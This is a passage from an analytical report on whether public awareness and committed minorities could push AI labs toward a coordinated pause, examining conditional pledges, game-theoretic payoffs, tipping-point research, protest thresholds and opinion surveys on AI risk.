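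Nobody told these respondents the true figure, so the survey does not show what correcting them would do. People whose guess was one percentage point higher were 0.46 points more likely to be willing themselves. If higher guesses cause greater willingness, closing the 26-point gap would raise willingness by about 12 points. But generous people may assume that others are like them. The gap may also be partly an illusion, because respondents could say yes to an interviewer without having to pay, and some may have been guessing how many people would really pay. In a related American sample, those who said yes gave 43 per cent more to a climate charity, which makes the answers more believable but doesn't show that 69 per cent of the world would pay every month.

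### Promising to pause if the others do

A frontier developer that wants to slow down also depends on what others do. Max Tegmark, who organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, told The Guardian that many corporate leaders privately wanted one but "were trapped in this race to the bottom". If he is right, each leader would need to know that rivals will pause, not just that they want to.

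A conditional pledge is meant to provide this assurance. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) describes a San Francisco protest whose single demand was that the head of every major AI lab publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same. A signer gives up nothing while any of the others refuses. The pledge works like the agreement among homeowners in which everyone pays or nobody does.

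Other proposals set different conditions. *Coordinated Pausing* suggested that all frontier developers should stop certain work when safety tests find dangerous capabilities. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggested a pledge for individual researchers, who would leave capability work for some months if enough of their peers at all the frontier labs made the same pledge.

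Whether such a pledge can hold depends on what a lab gains by racing while the others pause. The tables score each outcome for two labs, A and B, by how much each lab values it, with A's score first in each cell. Each lab gets 3 if both pause and 1 if both race. A lab that pauses alone gets 0. In the first table, a lab that races alone gets 2.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
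| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to pause, A does better by pausing (3 against 2). If A expects B to race, A does better by racing (1 against 0). Both pausing and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, as with the seminar that could have either 5 regulars or 40. Without a pledge, A should pause only if it thinks B is at least 50 per cent likely to pause. A credible conditional pledge lets A commit to pausing without the risk of pausing alone. Once both have paused, neither gains by breaking the pledge.

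More labs make this harder. Suppose a pause is worth 3 if all five labs stop, and 0 otherwise. If the four rivals decide independently, each must be at least 84 per cent likely to stop before the fifth should stop. With ten labs, the figure is 93 per cent.

In the second table, a lab that races alone gets 4, perhaps because it expects a lasting commercial or military lead.

| | B pauses | B races |
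|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both labs would rather pause together than race together, and both might sign the pledge, but each would gain a point by breaking it. The pledge can't hold without enforcement. The penalty for cheating would have to exceed 1 point, or 2 points if cheats had only a 50 per cent chance of getting caught.

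Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) places the labs in the second table. But its main observation, that any lab would be worse off if it stopped alone, is true in both tables, and so is Tegmark's account. To know which table applies, one would have to know what a lab would do if all its rivals had really stopped.

Public statements don't settle it either. Sloan quotes the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, as expecting that the company would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. PauseAI (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would support a pause in principle. These statements may be sincere, but even a lab that intended to cheat would have reason to make them, because in both tables a lab benefits when its rival pauses, whatever it plans to do itself.

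Information about the danger could change which table applies. A lab head who believes a lone racer would probably lose control of its own AI should value racing alone less than one who expects to win does. If every lab head came to believe this, the payoffs could change from those in the second table to those in the first. Each would also have to know that the others believed it, because a lab head who suspects a rival is unconvinced will expect that rival to race, and so will race too.

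### What verification adds

In the first table, verification may be all that the labs need. Each lab wants to pause if the others have, so inspectors who can confirm that the others have stopped remove the main reason to keep racing. The Anthropic Institute's statement depends on having systems that can show whether developers worldwide have stopped and whether any are secretly jumping ahead.

In the second table, proof that B has stopped makes racing more attractive to A, because A can then get 4 by racing. Verification therefore helps only if cheats are penalized. Fortune (2026) reports that the labs want neutral, government-backed rules that would verify a slowdown and bind every company at once, and that some experts compare such rules to nuclear arms control.

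The labs could also enforce the pledge themselves by going back to racing as soon as they caught a cheat. Suppose the scores in the second table are monthly. A cheat gets 4 a month instead of 3 until the others find out, then 1 a month once everyone is racing. A lab gains by cheating only if it can hide it for more than two-thirds of the remaining months. Inspectors who need two months to catch a cheat can deter cheating with a year left, but not with two months left. A pause with a known end date is therefore fragile, since a lab that expects cheating near the end has reason to cheat first. The calculation assumes that the others can catch up. If two months of secret work gave one lab a permanent lead, the others would go back to racing too late to close the gap.

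Some critics reject the assumptions behind both tables. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, whose response to the July letter was "They could just stop." In the tables' terms, his response implies that a lab which pauses alone gets more than 0. If that lab got more than 1, pausing would be the better choice in the first table whatever the others did, and nobody would need a pledge.

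The economist Christian Catalini asked in the same article why China would wait if American labs slowed down. Under a conditional pledge, American labs would not have to slow down alone, because they would carry on if Chinese labs did. The drawback is that one refusal anywhere releases everyone, so a lab head who is confident that somebody will refuse can sign without expecting to give anything up.

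### Forged support

If people act on how much support they think a cause has, someone can try to fake that support. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models a small revolutionary group that uses violence to convince the public that opposition to the government is widespread. AI offers a less dangerous way to produce a similar effect.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions, and work across platforms with little human supervision. One operator could run thousands of fake personas. They could join many separate communities, express the same opinion in each community's style, and like one another's posts until the opinion appeared to have majority support in all of them.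 Schroeder and colleagues call this "synthetic consensus" and expect it to work because people adjust their views to their peers more than to evidence.

In Kuran's example with a tipping point of 20 per cent, a forger would need to deceive people only until real supporters took over. The result could be misleading, because Kuran's model allows a movement to end with unanimous public support, even from people who privately disagree. A forger could also make the supporters of a pause feel alone. But where private opposition is too weak for any guess to start a revolution, faked support fades as soon as the forger stops.

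Schroeder and colleagues discuss Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its material, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. However, the operation also sought to spread distrust, and it relied on human staff, whose work AI can do faster and at lower cost. The paper's claims about what swarms could do to public opinion are mostly projections.

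Platforms can look for accounts whose activity is too well coordinated to be independent, without judging whether their posts are true. However, real campaigns also produce sudden bursts of similar messages, and swarms can learn to imitate them. Proof that each account belongs to a human would help more, but millions of people online lack identification, biometric checks threaten privacy, criminals can hijack verified accounts, and dissidents may need to stay anonymous. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest letting people post anonymously once they have been verified as human. They want to make forgery harder and do not expect to eliminate it.

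Publicity about fake accounts also hurts genuine campaigns, because opponents can dismiss real supporters as bots. Online support then stops creating common knowledge, even when it is real, because nobody can be sure that others believe it is real. Support that people show in person or through a properly sampled survey is harder to fake or dismiss.

Signature lists are easy to corrupt even without AI. TechYes published a warning that people had added false names to the 2023 pause letter as a joke, including that of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. False names would do more damage to the proposed researchers' pledge, which takes effect once enough people have signed. A few hundred fake signatures could lead real researchers to stop work because they believed a large part of the industry was stopping too, so the organisers would have to confirm where each signer works before counting the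 name. A pledge among lab heads has few signers, all of them well known, so their identities are easier to check than whether their companies have actually paused.

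## Where the figures of 10, 25 and 3.5 per cent come from

People who argue that a minority can change a society often cite 10, 25 or 3.5 per cent as the size it has to reach. These are shares of different things, and only the 3.5 per cent figure comes from real political conflicts.

| Figure | People in the share | What they do | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Simulated people | Repeat one opinion and never give it up | Everyone else's opinion |
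| 25% | Players whom researchers planted in an online game | Keep entering the same name | The name that the other players use |
| 3.5% | Inhabitants of a country | Take part in a campaign's largest event | The government falls or a territory becomes independent |

All three figures refer to people who do something, so surveys of how many Americans have heard that AI might cause human extinction do not measure progress towards any of them.

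### Ten per cent: a simulation

Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, simulated a population in which each person holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, a randomly chosen person voices one of their opinions to someone else. If the listener already holds that opinion, both people keep only that opinion. If not, the listener adds it.

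Everyone starts with opinion B except a committed minority, who hold A and never change. Someone who holds B and listens to a committed member comes away with both opinions, and their next conversation may leave them with only A or only B. While the minority is small, most people hold B, so nearly all of those with both opinions go back to B. With 5 per cent committed, the model's equations settle with about 89 per cent of the population holding only B and fewer than 1 per cent converted to A alone. With just under 9.8 per cent committed, 65 per cent still hold only B, but above 9.8 per cent B dies out.

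In a finite population the minority always wins eventually, because a lucky run of conversations will carry it over the threshold. But below the threshold, the wait grows exponentially with the size of the population, so in a large one the change would never happen in practice. Above it, the wait grows only with the logarithm of the population, so a million people take about twice as long to convert as a thousand.

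These assumptions make it easier for the minority to win people over, because nobody has a reason to prefer B, people lose nothing by changing their minds, and two conversations can be enough to persuade them. Xie and colleagues recommend the model for opinions that people have little to lose by changing or that they change without deliberating.

The model also has no committed supporters of B, whereas a campaign to restrain AI would face committed opponents. Under the same rules, if 5 per cent of the population were committed to B, the minority would need about 11 per cent to win, and if 10 per cent were, it would need about 13 per cent. If more than about 16 per cent are committed on each side, there is no tipping point, and opinion shifts gradually as either camp grows.

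Xie and colleagues observe, as a historical parallel, that the American civil rights movement began shortly after the African-American share of the population passed 10 per cent. This is weak support, because being African-American is not the same as being a committed activist, and the share was above 10 per cent throughout the nineteenth century by census counts.

Other versions of the model give different figures. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) models a population in which some people communicate more than others. A minority made up of highly communicative activists needed only about a tenth as many members as one chosen at random, but partisan divisions made change harder. *Role of Committed Minorities in Times of Crisis* (2012) models a committed minority that has a negligible effect while consensus is strong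 but can win everyone over during a crisis. This fits the belief of some AI campaigners that they are preparing for a sudden event, but it reflects an assumption about how people influence one another, which the simulation cannot confirm.

*The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a primer on such models, gives the 10 per cent threshold in the same section as real changes in attitudes to same-sex relationships and drugs. Readers could easily mistake the figure for a measurement of how those changes happened.

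### Twenty-five per cent: naming a face for ten cents

Centola, Becker and colleagues tested the idea on people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), recruiting 194 volunteers online and placing them in ten groups of 20 to 30. Each group saw a picture of one face. In every round, players were paired at random and each typed a name for the face. Both earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Players saw only their partners' answers, but every group soon settled on a single name.

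Some players in each group were working for the researchers. Once the group had settled on a name, these planted players all switched to a different one and kept using it. In five groups they made up less than 25 per cent of the total, and on average only 6 per cent of the other players, or about one person per group, were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, the planted share was 25 per cent or more. At shares of 25 to 27 per cent, 72 to 100 per cent of the other players adopted the new name, and at 31 per cent everyone did. In one matched pair, the groups differed by a single planted player, and the new name took over only in the group with the extra one.

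The largest minority that failed made up 21 per cent of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25 per cent. No group had a minority between those sizes, so the experiment alone cannot place the threshold more exactly. Ten groups is a small sample, but the difference in results between the smaller and larger minorities is too large to put down to chance easily.

Centola and colleagues had reason to expect a threshold near 25 per cent. In their model, each player remembers the names that partners used in the last *M* interactions and chooses the most frequent one. From earlier games on the same website, they estimated that *M* was about 12, which put the threshold for a large population at about 24 per cent.

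The length of players' memory matters because the minority needs luck to win its first converts. Suppose a quarter of a player's partners use the new name and the rest use the old one. The chance that the new name turns up at least 7 times in 12 interactions is about 1.4 per cent. With many players and many rounds, somebody will soon see such a run and switch, which makes the next run more likely. At that share, a player who remembers 100 interactions will practically never see the new name in most of them. The chance rises to a similar level, about 1.7 per cent, only when the minority reaches 40 per cent, which was also the threshold for a memory of 100 in the researchers' simulations.

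This model differs from the one Xie and colleagues used only in the rule for choosing a name. In their version, people who hold both opinions pick one at random. Here they pick whichever they have seen most often, and that change alone moves the threshold from 10 to 24 per cent. Applying either figure to a real dispute requires knowing how the people in it make up their minds, and nobody has measured that for disputes about AI.

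Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not a universal value. In their simulations, a minority of less than 10 per cent could win if people valued the new name twice as much as the old one. A committed minority could still overturn the old name when people valued it twice as much as the new one. But everyone in the game still wants above all to match their partner, and would rather use a name they dislike than keep losing money.

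### When people care which side wins

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) built a game in which the first people to change lose the most. They divided 1,020 participants into 54 groups, usually of 20. In each round, randomly paired players each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Over many rounds, players began at random to earn more from green, until all of them did. Everyone knew how quickly this was happening. Players who failed to match their partner paid a penalty, which was larger the more people were choosing the other colour.

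The researchers suggest reading the shift in earnings as the gradual arrival of information about a better alternative. On that reading, the experiment tests what an informed population does when acting on the information is costly.

Let *b* be the extra earnings from green, *p* the maximum penalty and *q* the share of people who have already switched. If the penalty rises in step with the number on the other side, a player who picks green gains *b* and loses *p*(1 − *q*)² on average, while a player who stays with blue loses *pq*². Green pays better when

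*b* − *p*(1 − *q*)² > −*pq*²

which simplifies to

*q* > 0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*

If the gain is 40 per cent of the maximum penalty, for example, green becomes the better choice once 30 per cent have switched. If the gain is only 14 per cent of the penalty, the threshold is 43 per cent.

Some players will switch earlier because they expect their example to make the change happen sooner. Allowing for these players, the researchers predicted that groups with a threshold below 35 per cent would switch and that groups with a higher threshold would not. They ran games with thresholds of 23, 30 and 43 per cent, among other conditions, and the model correctly predicted the outcome in 96 per cent of groups.

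The 43 per cent games are the most relevant to premise 2. Everyone in them comes to prefer green and can work out that the others do too, yet the prediction is that blue survives. In another condition, the players set the penalty themselves but made it too high, and the norm that hurt them all persisted. People who switched first tended to tolerate risk better and dislike conformity more than others did. According to The Living Library's summary of the published paper, policies that gave people a common understanding of the benefits made a beneficial change more likely, which agrees with the earlier argument about common knowledge.

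Everyone in these games ends up wanting the same thing, but in a dispute over profit or power, some people lose if the change happens. The formula gives a rough idea of how they will behave. If *b* is zero, as when nobody minds which name wins, a person switches once half of the others have. Someone whose loss from switching is half the maximum penalty waits for 75 per cent. Someone whose loss equals or exceeds the maximum penalty never switches, however many others do.

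An AI company that expects to make billions from its next model is in this last position if disapproval is the worst penalty it faces for continuing. A law or a loss of customers would raise the penalty and might change its choice. Having more people disapprove would not have that effect unless they helped bring about the law or the loss of customers.

The naming game also gives every player the same weight and pairs players at random, so nobody can avoid the committed minority. Executives and ministers, however, choose most of the people they listen to. A group can settle on a new name only if most of its members use it, whereas a single developer can defeat a halt by carrying on.

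Some of what AI campaigners want is closer to a naming game. A researcher deciding whether to mention extinction at a conference may care mainly about not seeming odd to colleagues, and has little money at stake. A committed minority could plausibly change what people in a field feel able to say about a risk, but companies could still go on building the same things.

### When a choice becomes a badge

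People can also resist for reasons other than money. Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022), in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, ran a matching game with about 800 Americans around the 2020 presidential election. Each group of 12 consisted entirely of Democrats or entirely of Republicans, but participants were not told this. Some groups chose between the symbols @ and #, while others chose between pictures of a triumphant Joe Biden and a triumphant Donald Trump. The pictures did not affect anyone's earnings.

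After each group had settled on an option, the researchers offered about half of its members a large payment for choosing the other one, whatever their partners did. The remaining members still earned more by matching their partners. *Group identities make social tipping unreliable*, a plain account of the study, explains that the team chose such a large share as a precaution.

With neutral symbols, the new option spread from the half of the group that the researchers had paid to roughly 85 per cent, which is 69 per cent of the way to the whole group. With the political pictures, there was no sign that it spread beyond the paid half. Some people refused to choose the opposing candidate's picture even though they could have earned more by doing so, and the groups stayed split, earning less than they could have in round after round.

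The party pictures stopped the spread even though half of a group was offered a strong reason to change, which should have been more than enough by the standard of the 25 per cent figure. This happened although everyone in a group supported the same party and the choice had no political consequences. Among people who saw the pictures, those with stronger feelings for one side and against the other were less likely to switch. A movement to restrain AI could meet the same resistance if voters came to see the cause as belonging to one party.

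Ehret and colleagues suggest weakening the link between a behaviour and a political party before promoting the behaviour. They cite a CNN advertisement from the pandemic, which told viewers that a mask was "not a political statement" before asking them to wear one. They know of no evidence that the advertisement worked, and note that many conservatives distrust CNN.

### How far thresholds can vary

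Language models can play the naming game too, and experimenters can repeat it many times under identical conditions. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, created populations of 24 or 48 agents from each of four models. The agents met in random pairs, chose between two letters, and won points for matching. Each agent could see only its last few interactions. Once a population had agreed on a letter, the researchers added agents that always used the other one.

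The share needed to overturn the agreement ranged from 2 per cent (one agent among 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the population had started with. Individual agents showed no preference between the two letters before playing, but one letter tended to win as they interacted, and populations gave it up less easily. In one model, populations that started with the weaker letter moved to the stronger one without any committed agents.

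At a threshold of 67 per cent, the committed group is a majority, so the idea of a decisive minority fails in that case. The thresholds varied widely even though the rules were almost the same throughout and the agents were choosing between two meaningless letters. Interviewing the agents one at a time at the start would have revealed no difference that explained this variation.

Critics objected that the models might have reproduced what they had read about such experiments in their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that agents with no initial preference still developed shared ones, and that small committed minorities overturned conventions, in line with human experiments and theory. The reply is more persuasive on shared preferences than on minorities, since neither 2 nor 67 per cent is close to what Centola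 and colleagues found. Ashery and colleagues had also repeated parts of the study with random strings instead of letters and found similar collective preferences.

Agents that remember five interactions are a poor guide to how people behave, and Ashery and colleagues do not present them as substitutes for people. The experiment does show that several similar populations can each have a tipping point without sharing a single percentage.

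### Three and a half per cent: people in the streets

The figure of 3.5 per cent comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. With Maria Stephan, Chenoweth built a database of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Each had at least 1,000 participants and sought to overthrow a government or win territorial independence. A campaign counted as a success only if it achieved its full aims within a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to that result.

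More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the armed ones. Chenoweth then observed that no campaign in the data had failed after 3.5 per cent of the population took part in a single peak event, and presented this as a rule in a 2013 talk.

According to Commons Library, a collection of resources for activists, the researchers measured participation by the number of people observed at a campaign's largest event, usually a mass demonstration. They did not add up attendance over the whole campaign. Chenoweth compares these people to the tip of an iceberg, because many more usually support a movement than march for it. A cause that only 3.5 per cent of a country supported would be very unpopular. For most of the historical campaigns, nobody conducted opinion polls to measure this wider support.

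The crowd may also be large partly because the opposition is already winning. As a government weakens, joining the opposition becomes safer, so more people turn out. If this happened often, governments would tend to fall after very large protests even when something earlier, such as a split in the army, had caused the fall.

Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls the figure a description of past movements and not necessarily a guide for future ones. The movement in Bahrain from 2011 to 2014 failed although more than 6 per cent of the population took part at its peak. Most of the nonviolent mass movements that succeeded never reached 3.5 per cent. Reaching the figure therefore doesn't guarantee success and isn't required for it, so it can't be a critical mass in the sense of premise 1.

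By 2025 Chenoweth had added further cautions. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* names Brunei as another country where a movement passed 3.5 per cent and failed, and reports that Chenoweth calls the figure a "rule of thumb". Success rates have also fallen, from 65 per cent in the 1990s to below 34 per cent since 2010. Chenoweth attributes the decline partly to governments controlling information, criminalising protest and training their security forces not to change sides. Saudi Arabia, for example, sent troops to Bahrain, and foreign soldiers are less likely to recognise relatives in the crowd.

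Another explanation is that digital tools have made it easier to bring thousands of people into the streets, so a large demonstration no longer conveys the same sense of crisis. The older movements had to organise and train for a long time before they could assemble 3.5 per cent of a country. A movement that treats the percentage as a target might reach it without that preparation. According to Commons Library, Chenoweth says nobody knows whether the rule will hold once people consciously aim for it.

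Chenoweth also warns that the rule may not apply to movements with other kinds of goals. A campaign to pause AI development does not seek to remove a government, and usually wants the government to use its power over companies. It is also unclear which population to count. In the United States, 3.5 per cent is nearly 12 million people. For a worldwide halt, it would be about 280 million, and a crowd of that size spread across a hundred countries might not put much pressure on any single government.

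Large crowds mattered partly because they led officials, business leaders and soldiers to stop cooperating with the government. Harvard Magazine reports that in recent work by Chenoweth and colleagues, campaigns that concentrated on such people sometimes set off a cascade of defections with very few participants. This favours the narrower versions of the critical-mass argument, which focus on staff and decision-makers, though leaving a profitable company is a different choice from defecting from a collapsing dictatorship.

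### Whether anyone can test the theory

If nobody states the threshold beforehand, a threshold theory can explain every outcome, and no result could count against premise 1. Supporters can say that a winning campaign reached critical mass, and that a losing one fell just short and the next attempt needs more volunteers and money.

So many thresholds have been published that a campaign with the support of a third of a population could still find one it had not reached. Ashery and colleagues cite theoretical models with thresholds between 10 and 40 per cent, studies of gender conventions in corporate leadership that suggest 30 to 40 per cent, and claims that as few as 0.3 per cent of people can set off large changes in language or society.

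VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, an article about the blue and green experiment, argues that the data that researchers previously relied on do not let them identify models that predict tipping. One reason prediction is hard, according to *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, is that people can share good reasons to change without changing what they expect of one another.

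The laboratory studies avoid the problem because the researchers committed to their thresholds in advance. Centola and colleagues estimated players' memory from earlier games and derived a threshold from it. Results would have cast doubt on the model if groups with 15 per cent planted players had tipped, or if the group with 31 per cent had not. Andreoni and colleagues calculated their thresholds from payments they had set themselves. Campaigners have no such figures for politicians or executives, so they cannot do the same calculation.

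Researchers can still check whether outcomes are distributed as a theory predicts. If people mainly want to match their neighbours, rates of a behaviour should cluster near zero and near 100 per cent, with few communities in between. Researchers looked for this pattern in rates of female genital cutting across 45 communities, because an influential theory held that families cut their daughters to match other families. They found no sign of the predicted gap between low and high rates in those communities.

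A campaign on AI could make its own prediction by naming the group, the act, the threshold and a date. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* measured a rate of growth at which the number of members of the US Congress who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control would rise from 40 to 134, a quarter of Congress, in just under ten months. Someone who believes in the 25 per cent figure could predict now that, once the number reaches 134, it will keep rising even if campaigners stop briefing members. The prediction would fail if the number then stalled whenever the briefings stopped, even if the person who made it said afterwards that the real threshold was 35 per cent.

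This test cannot separate the effect of the number of supporters from the effect of news, because a serious AI accident in the tenth month would also make more members speak out. Comparing many legislatures at once would deal with this better. A campaign could choose 40 chambers of American state legislatures and decide by lot whether to recruit 5, 15, 25 or 35 per cent of the members in each as open supporters. It would then stop work everywhere and, a year later, count how many of the other members had spoken out. National news would reach all 40 chambers, so it could not explain a difference between them.

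If each supporter helps equally, the count should rise steadily from the chambers with 5 per cent to those with 35. If there is a common threshold, the count should stay low and then jump. Thresholds might also differ from chamber to chamber, as they did among the language models. The average count would then rise smoothly, but individual chambers would still end up either almost silent or almost unanimous. That result would give campaigners evidence for premise 1, but no percentage to aim for.

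## What informing people about AI has changed

Premise 2, that informing people adds to the number who will act, is hard to test until someone says what "informed" means. A person can be informed about the danger of AI at four levels:

1. They have heard that advanced AI might escape human control or cause human extinction.
2. They understand the argument well enough to explain why a company could lose control of a system it built.
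3. They treat the danger as a priority when they compare it with prices, health or war.
4. They act on it, for example by marching, lobbying a politician or turning down a job.

Most surveys measure the first level or a mixture of the first and third, while the critical-mass argument depends on the fourth.

### How many people have heard

Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, has asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts people as aware if they list AI, robots or computers. The results appear in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk):

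| Survey | Share who listed AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Summer 2026 | 34% |

Because the pollster doesn't mention AI first, the method leaves out people who would merely agree with a suggestion. It also leaves out people who know about the risk but rank nuclear war, pandemics and climate change above it.

The Observatory recruits about 300 people through Prolific, a website that pays its members to answer surveys. Even if they were a random sample of Americans, the 10-point rise since December 2025 would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way. A real increase is therefore likely, but it could be as small as 3 points. The Observatory also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness is now growing faster, but the margin doesn't rule out the rise of 3 or 4 points that the pace of the previous 20 months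 would have produced by the summer. Prolific's members are not a random sample, and some gave careless or contradictory answers. The Observatory does not consider the 34 per cent very meaningful on its own and puts more weight on the trend.

Rethink Priorities (2024) asked people in Britain a similar question and estimated that 9 per cent of adults would name AI. That was close to the share for natural disasters (10 per cent) and far below the shares for climate change (58 per cent), nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42 per cent) and pandemics (37 per cent).

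### A reported collapse in concern

Some campaigners doubt that warnings about extinction work. As evidence, they report that the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that studies how to engage the public on AI, found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent in two years.

Seismic's own accounts don't fit a collapse in concern. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe, and when Seismic announced it, it claimed that concern about AI was about to become mainstream. Four months later, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Seismic staff and two colleagues, cited the same survey and said that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60 per cent. Seismic carried out that survey in June 2025, so the 67 per cent probably comes from an earlier poll, which may have used different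 wording or covered different countries.

The reported share of people concerned about AI can vary widely depending on which survey answers count as concern. In Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*, a survey of 1,509 American adults in the summer of 2025, 31 per cent were extremely concerned, 27 per cent very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned. The share could accurately be reported as 85, 58 or 31 per cent. Comparing 58 per cent from one poll with 31 per cent from another would show a steep fall even if nobody had changed their mind.

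The Seismic figure and the Observatory's series could also both be right, since more people could think of AI when asked about extinction while fewer say they are concerned about losing control. Pollsters who ask about concern suggest the subject to respondents, and "losing control" can mean anything from a hospital relying too heavily on software to human extinction. The reported fall is therefore weak evidence against the Observatory's rise, particularly since nobody has shown that the 67 and the 36 come from the same question.

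### Understanding it and putting it first

Few surveys check whether people can follow the argument, so the nearest evidence is about knowledge of AI in general. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, an overview of opinion research, concludes that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, although they can also be more worried about particular risks. People who are already enthusiastic about AI probably learn more about it, so this doesn't show that learning makes people optimistic. But it gives campaigners no reason to assume that a better-informed public will want restraint.

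There is a wide gap between believing that AI is dangerous and worrying about it. *Effective AI Outreach* compares two American results. In one, 22 per cent of people thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. In the other, 72 per cent worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life, and fewer than 10 per cent worried a lot. The post treats this gap as an opportunity, because many people already hold the belief and need only take it seriously. A less hopeful explanation is that people readily call something "moderately likely" when asked about it if they have never thought about it before.

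AI may have become a higher priority for the public. In Seismic's 2025 survey, people ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A year later, GZERO Media (2026) reported on a poll in countries from the United States to Vietnam in which people were more concerned about AI than about immigration, energy security or geopolitical rivalry. Different pollsters ran these surveys in different countries, so the change could be smaller than it looks. Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025) reported only a small rise in American concern over the year to December 2025, from 30 to 33 per cent.

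People can also worry about AI without opposing it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes growing nervousness in countries where most people still think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

### Which messages move people

Seismic and its partners also tried to find out what would move people from concern to action. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Respondents saw four messages in each of 15 rounds and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children came second and varied least. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and inequality and mental health did worse. Extinction came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth.

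A forced choice of this kind ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether the extinction messages would persuade more people than no message would. An average can also hide a minority who care intensely, and in Granovetter's model the people who act first matter more than the average person. Participants in the test also didn't have to act on the messages. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected the subject with politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

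Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial of 11 arguments with 3,467 participants. ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global* reports that AI's effects on the environment best predicted willingness to act. Jobs ranked much lower, and extinction again came last. Anger was more closely linked to action than fear or anxiety. Seismic had not tested any environmental messages, which may partly explain why jobs ranked first in its test.

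Researchers disagree about how much a message's style matters. Seismic's team found that theme mattered more than style, and one of its story-like messages, about a chatbot therapist, did badly. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, however, the most compelling account was a fictional story, set in the future, about an identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. A catastrophic subject can evidently hold people's attention if the story is about a particular victim, though extinction is harder to present that way.

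The same message came last in both tests, and some campaigners have concluded that the movement should change its message. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres are symptoms of the problem that worries extinction campaigners, which is that a few companies are gathering enormous power unchecked. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, calls such issues "side roads" to the same destination. Anton Leicht replies that a movement that campaigns on everything will drop extinction when a law is under discussion. He also thinks it could squander the field's main assets, its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation.

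The dispute depends on whether people who join over one issue later support the other. Some evidence suggests that the issues don't compete for attention. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that reading about catastrophe raised concern about it without lowering concern about present harms. This finding doesn't show that someone who objects to a data centre's water use will later campaign for a treaty on frontier development. Campaigners could find out by tracking what their recruits do over the next year.

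### What supporters have done

The most visible action has been signing public statements. No leading developer stopped work after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed. Signing takes only a minute, though, and puts most signers at the first or third level of being informed, not the fourth.

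Far fewer people have marched. Waging Nonviolence (2025) described protest against AI as scattered, local and not yet connected. Transformer estimated that the march against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men. The same article cited Seismic's finding that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, so the more worried group was underrepresented at the march.

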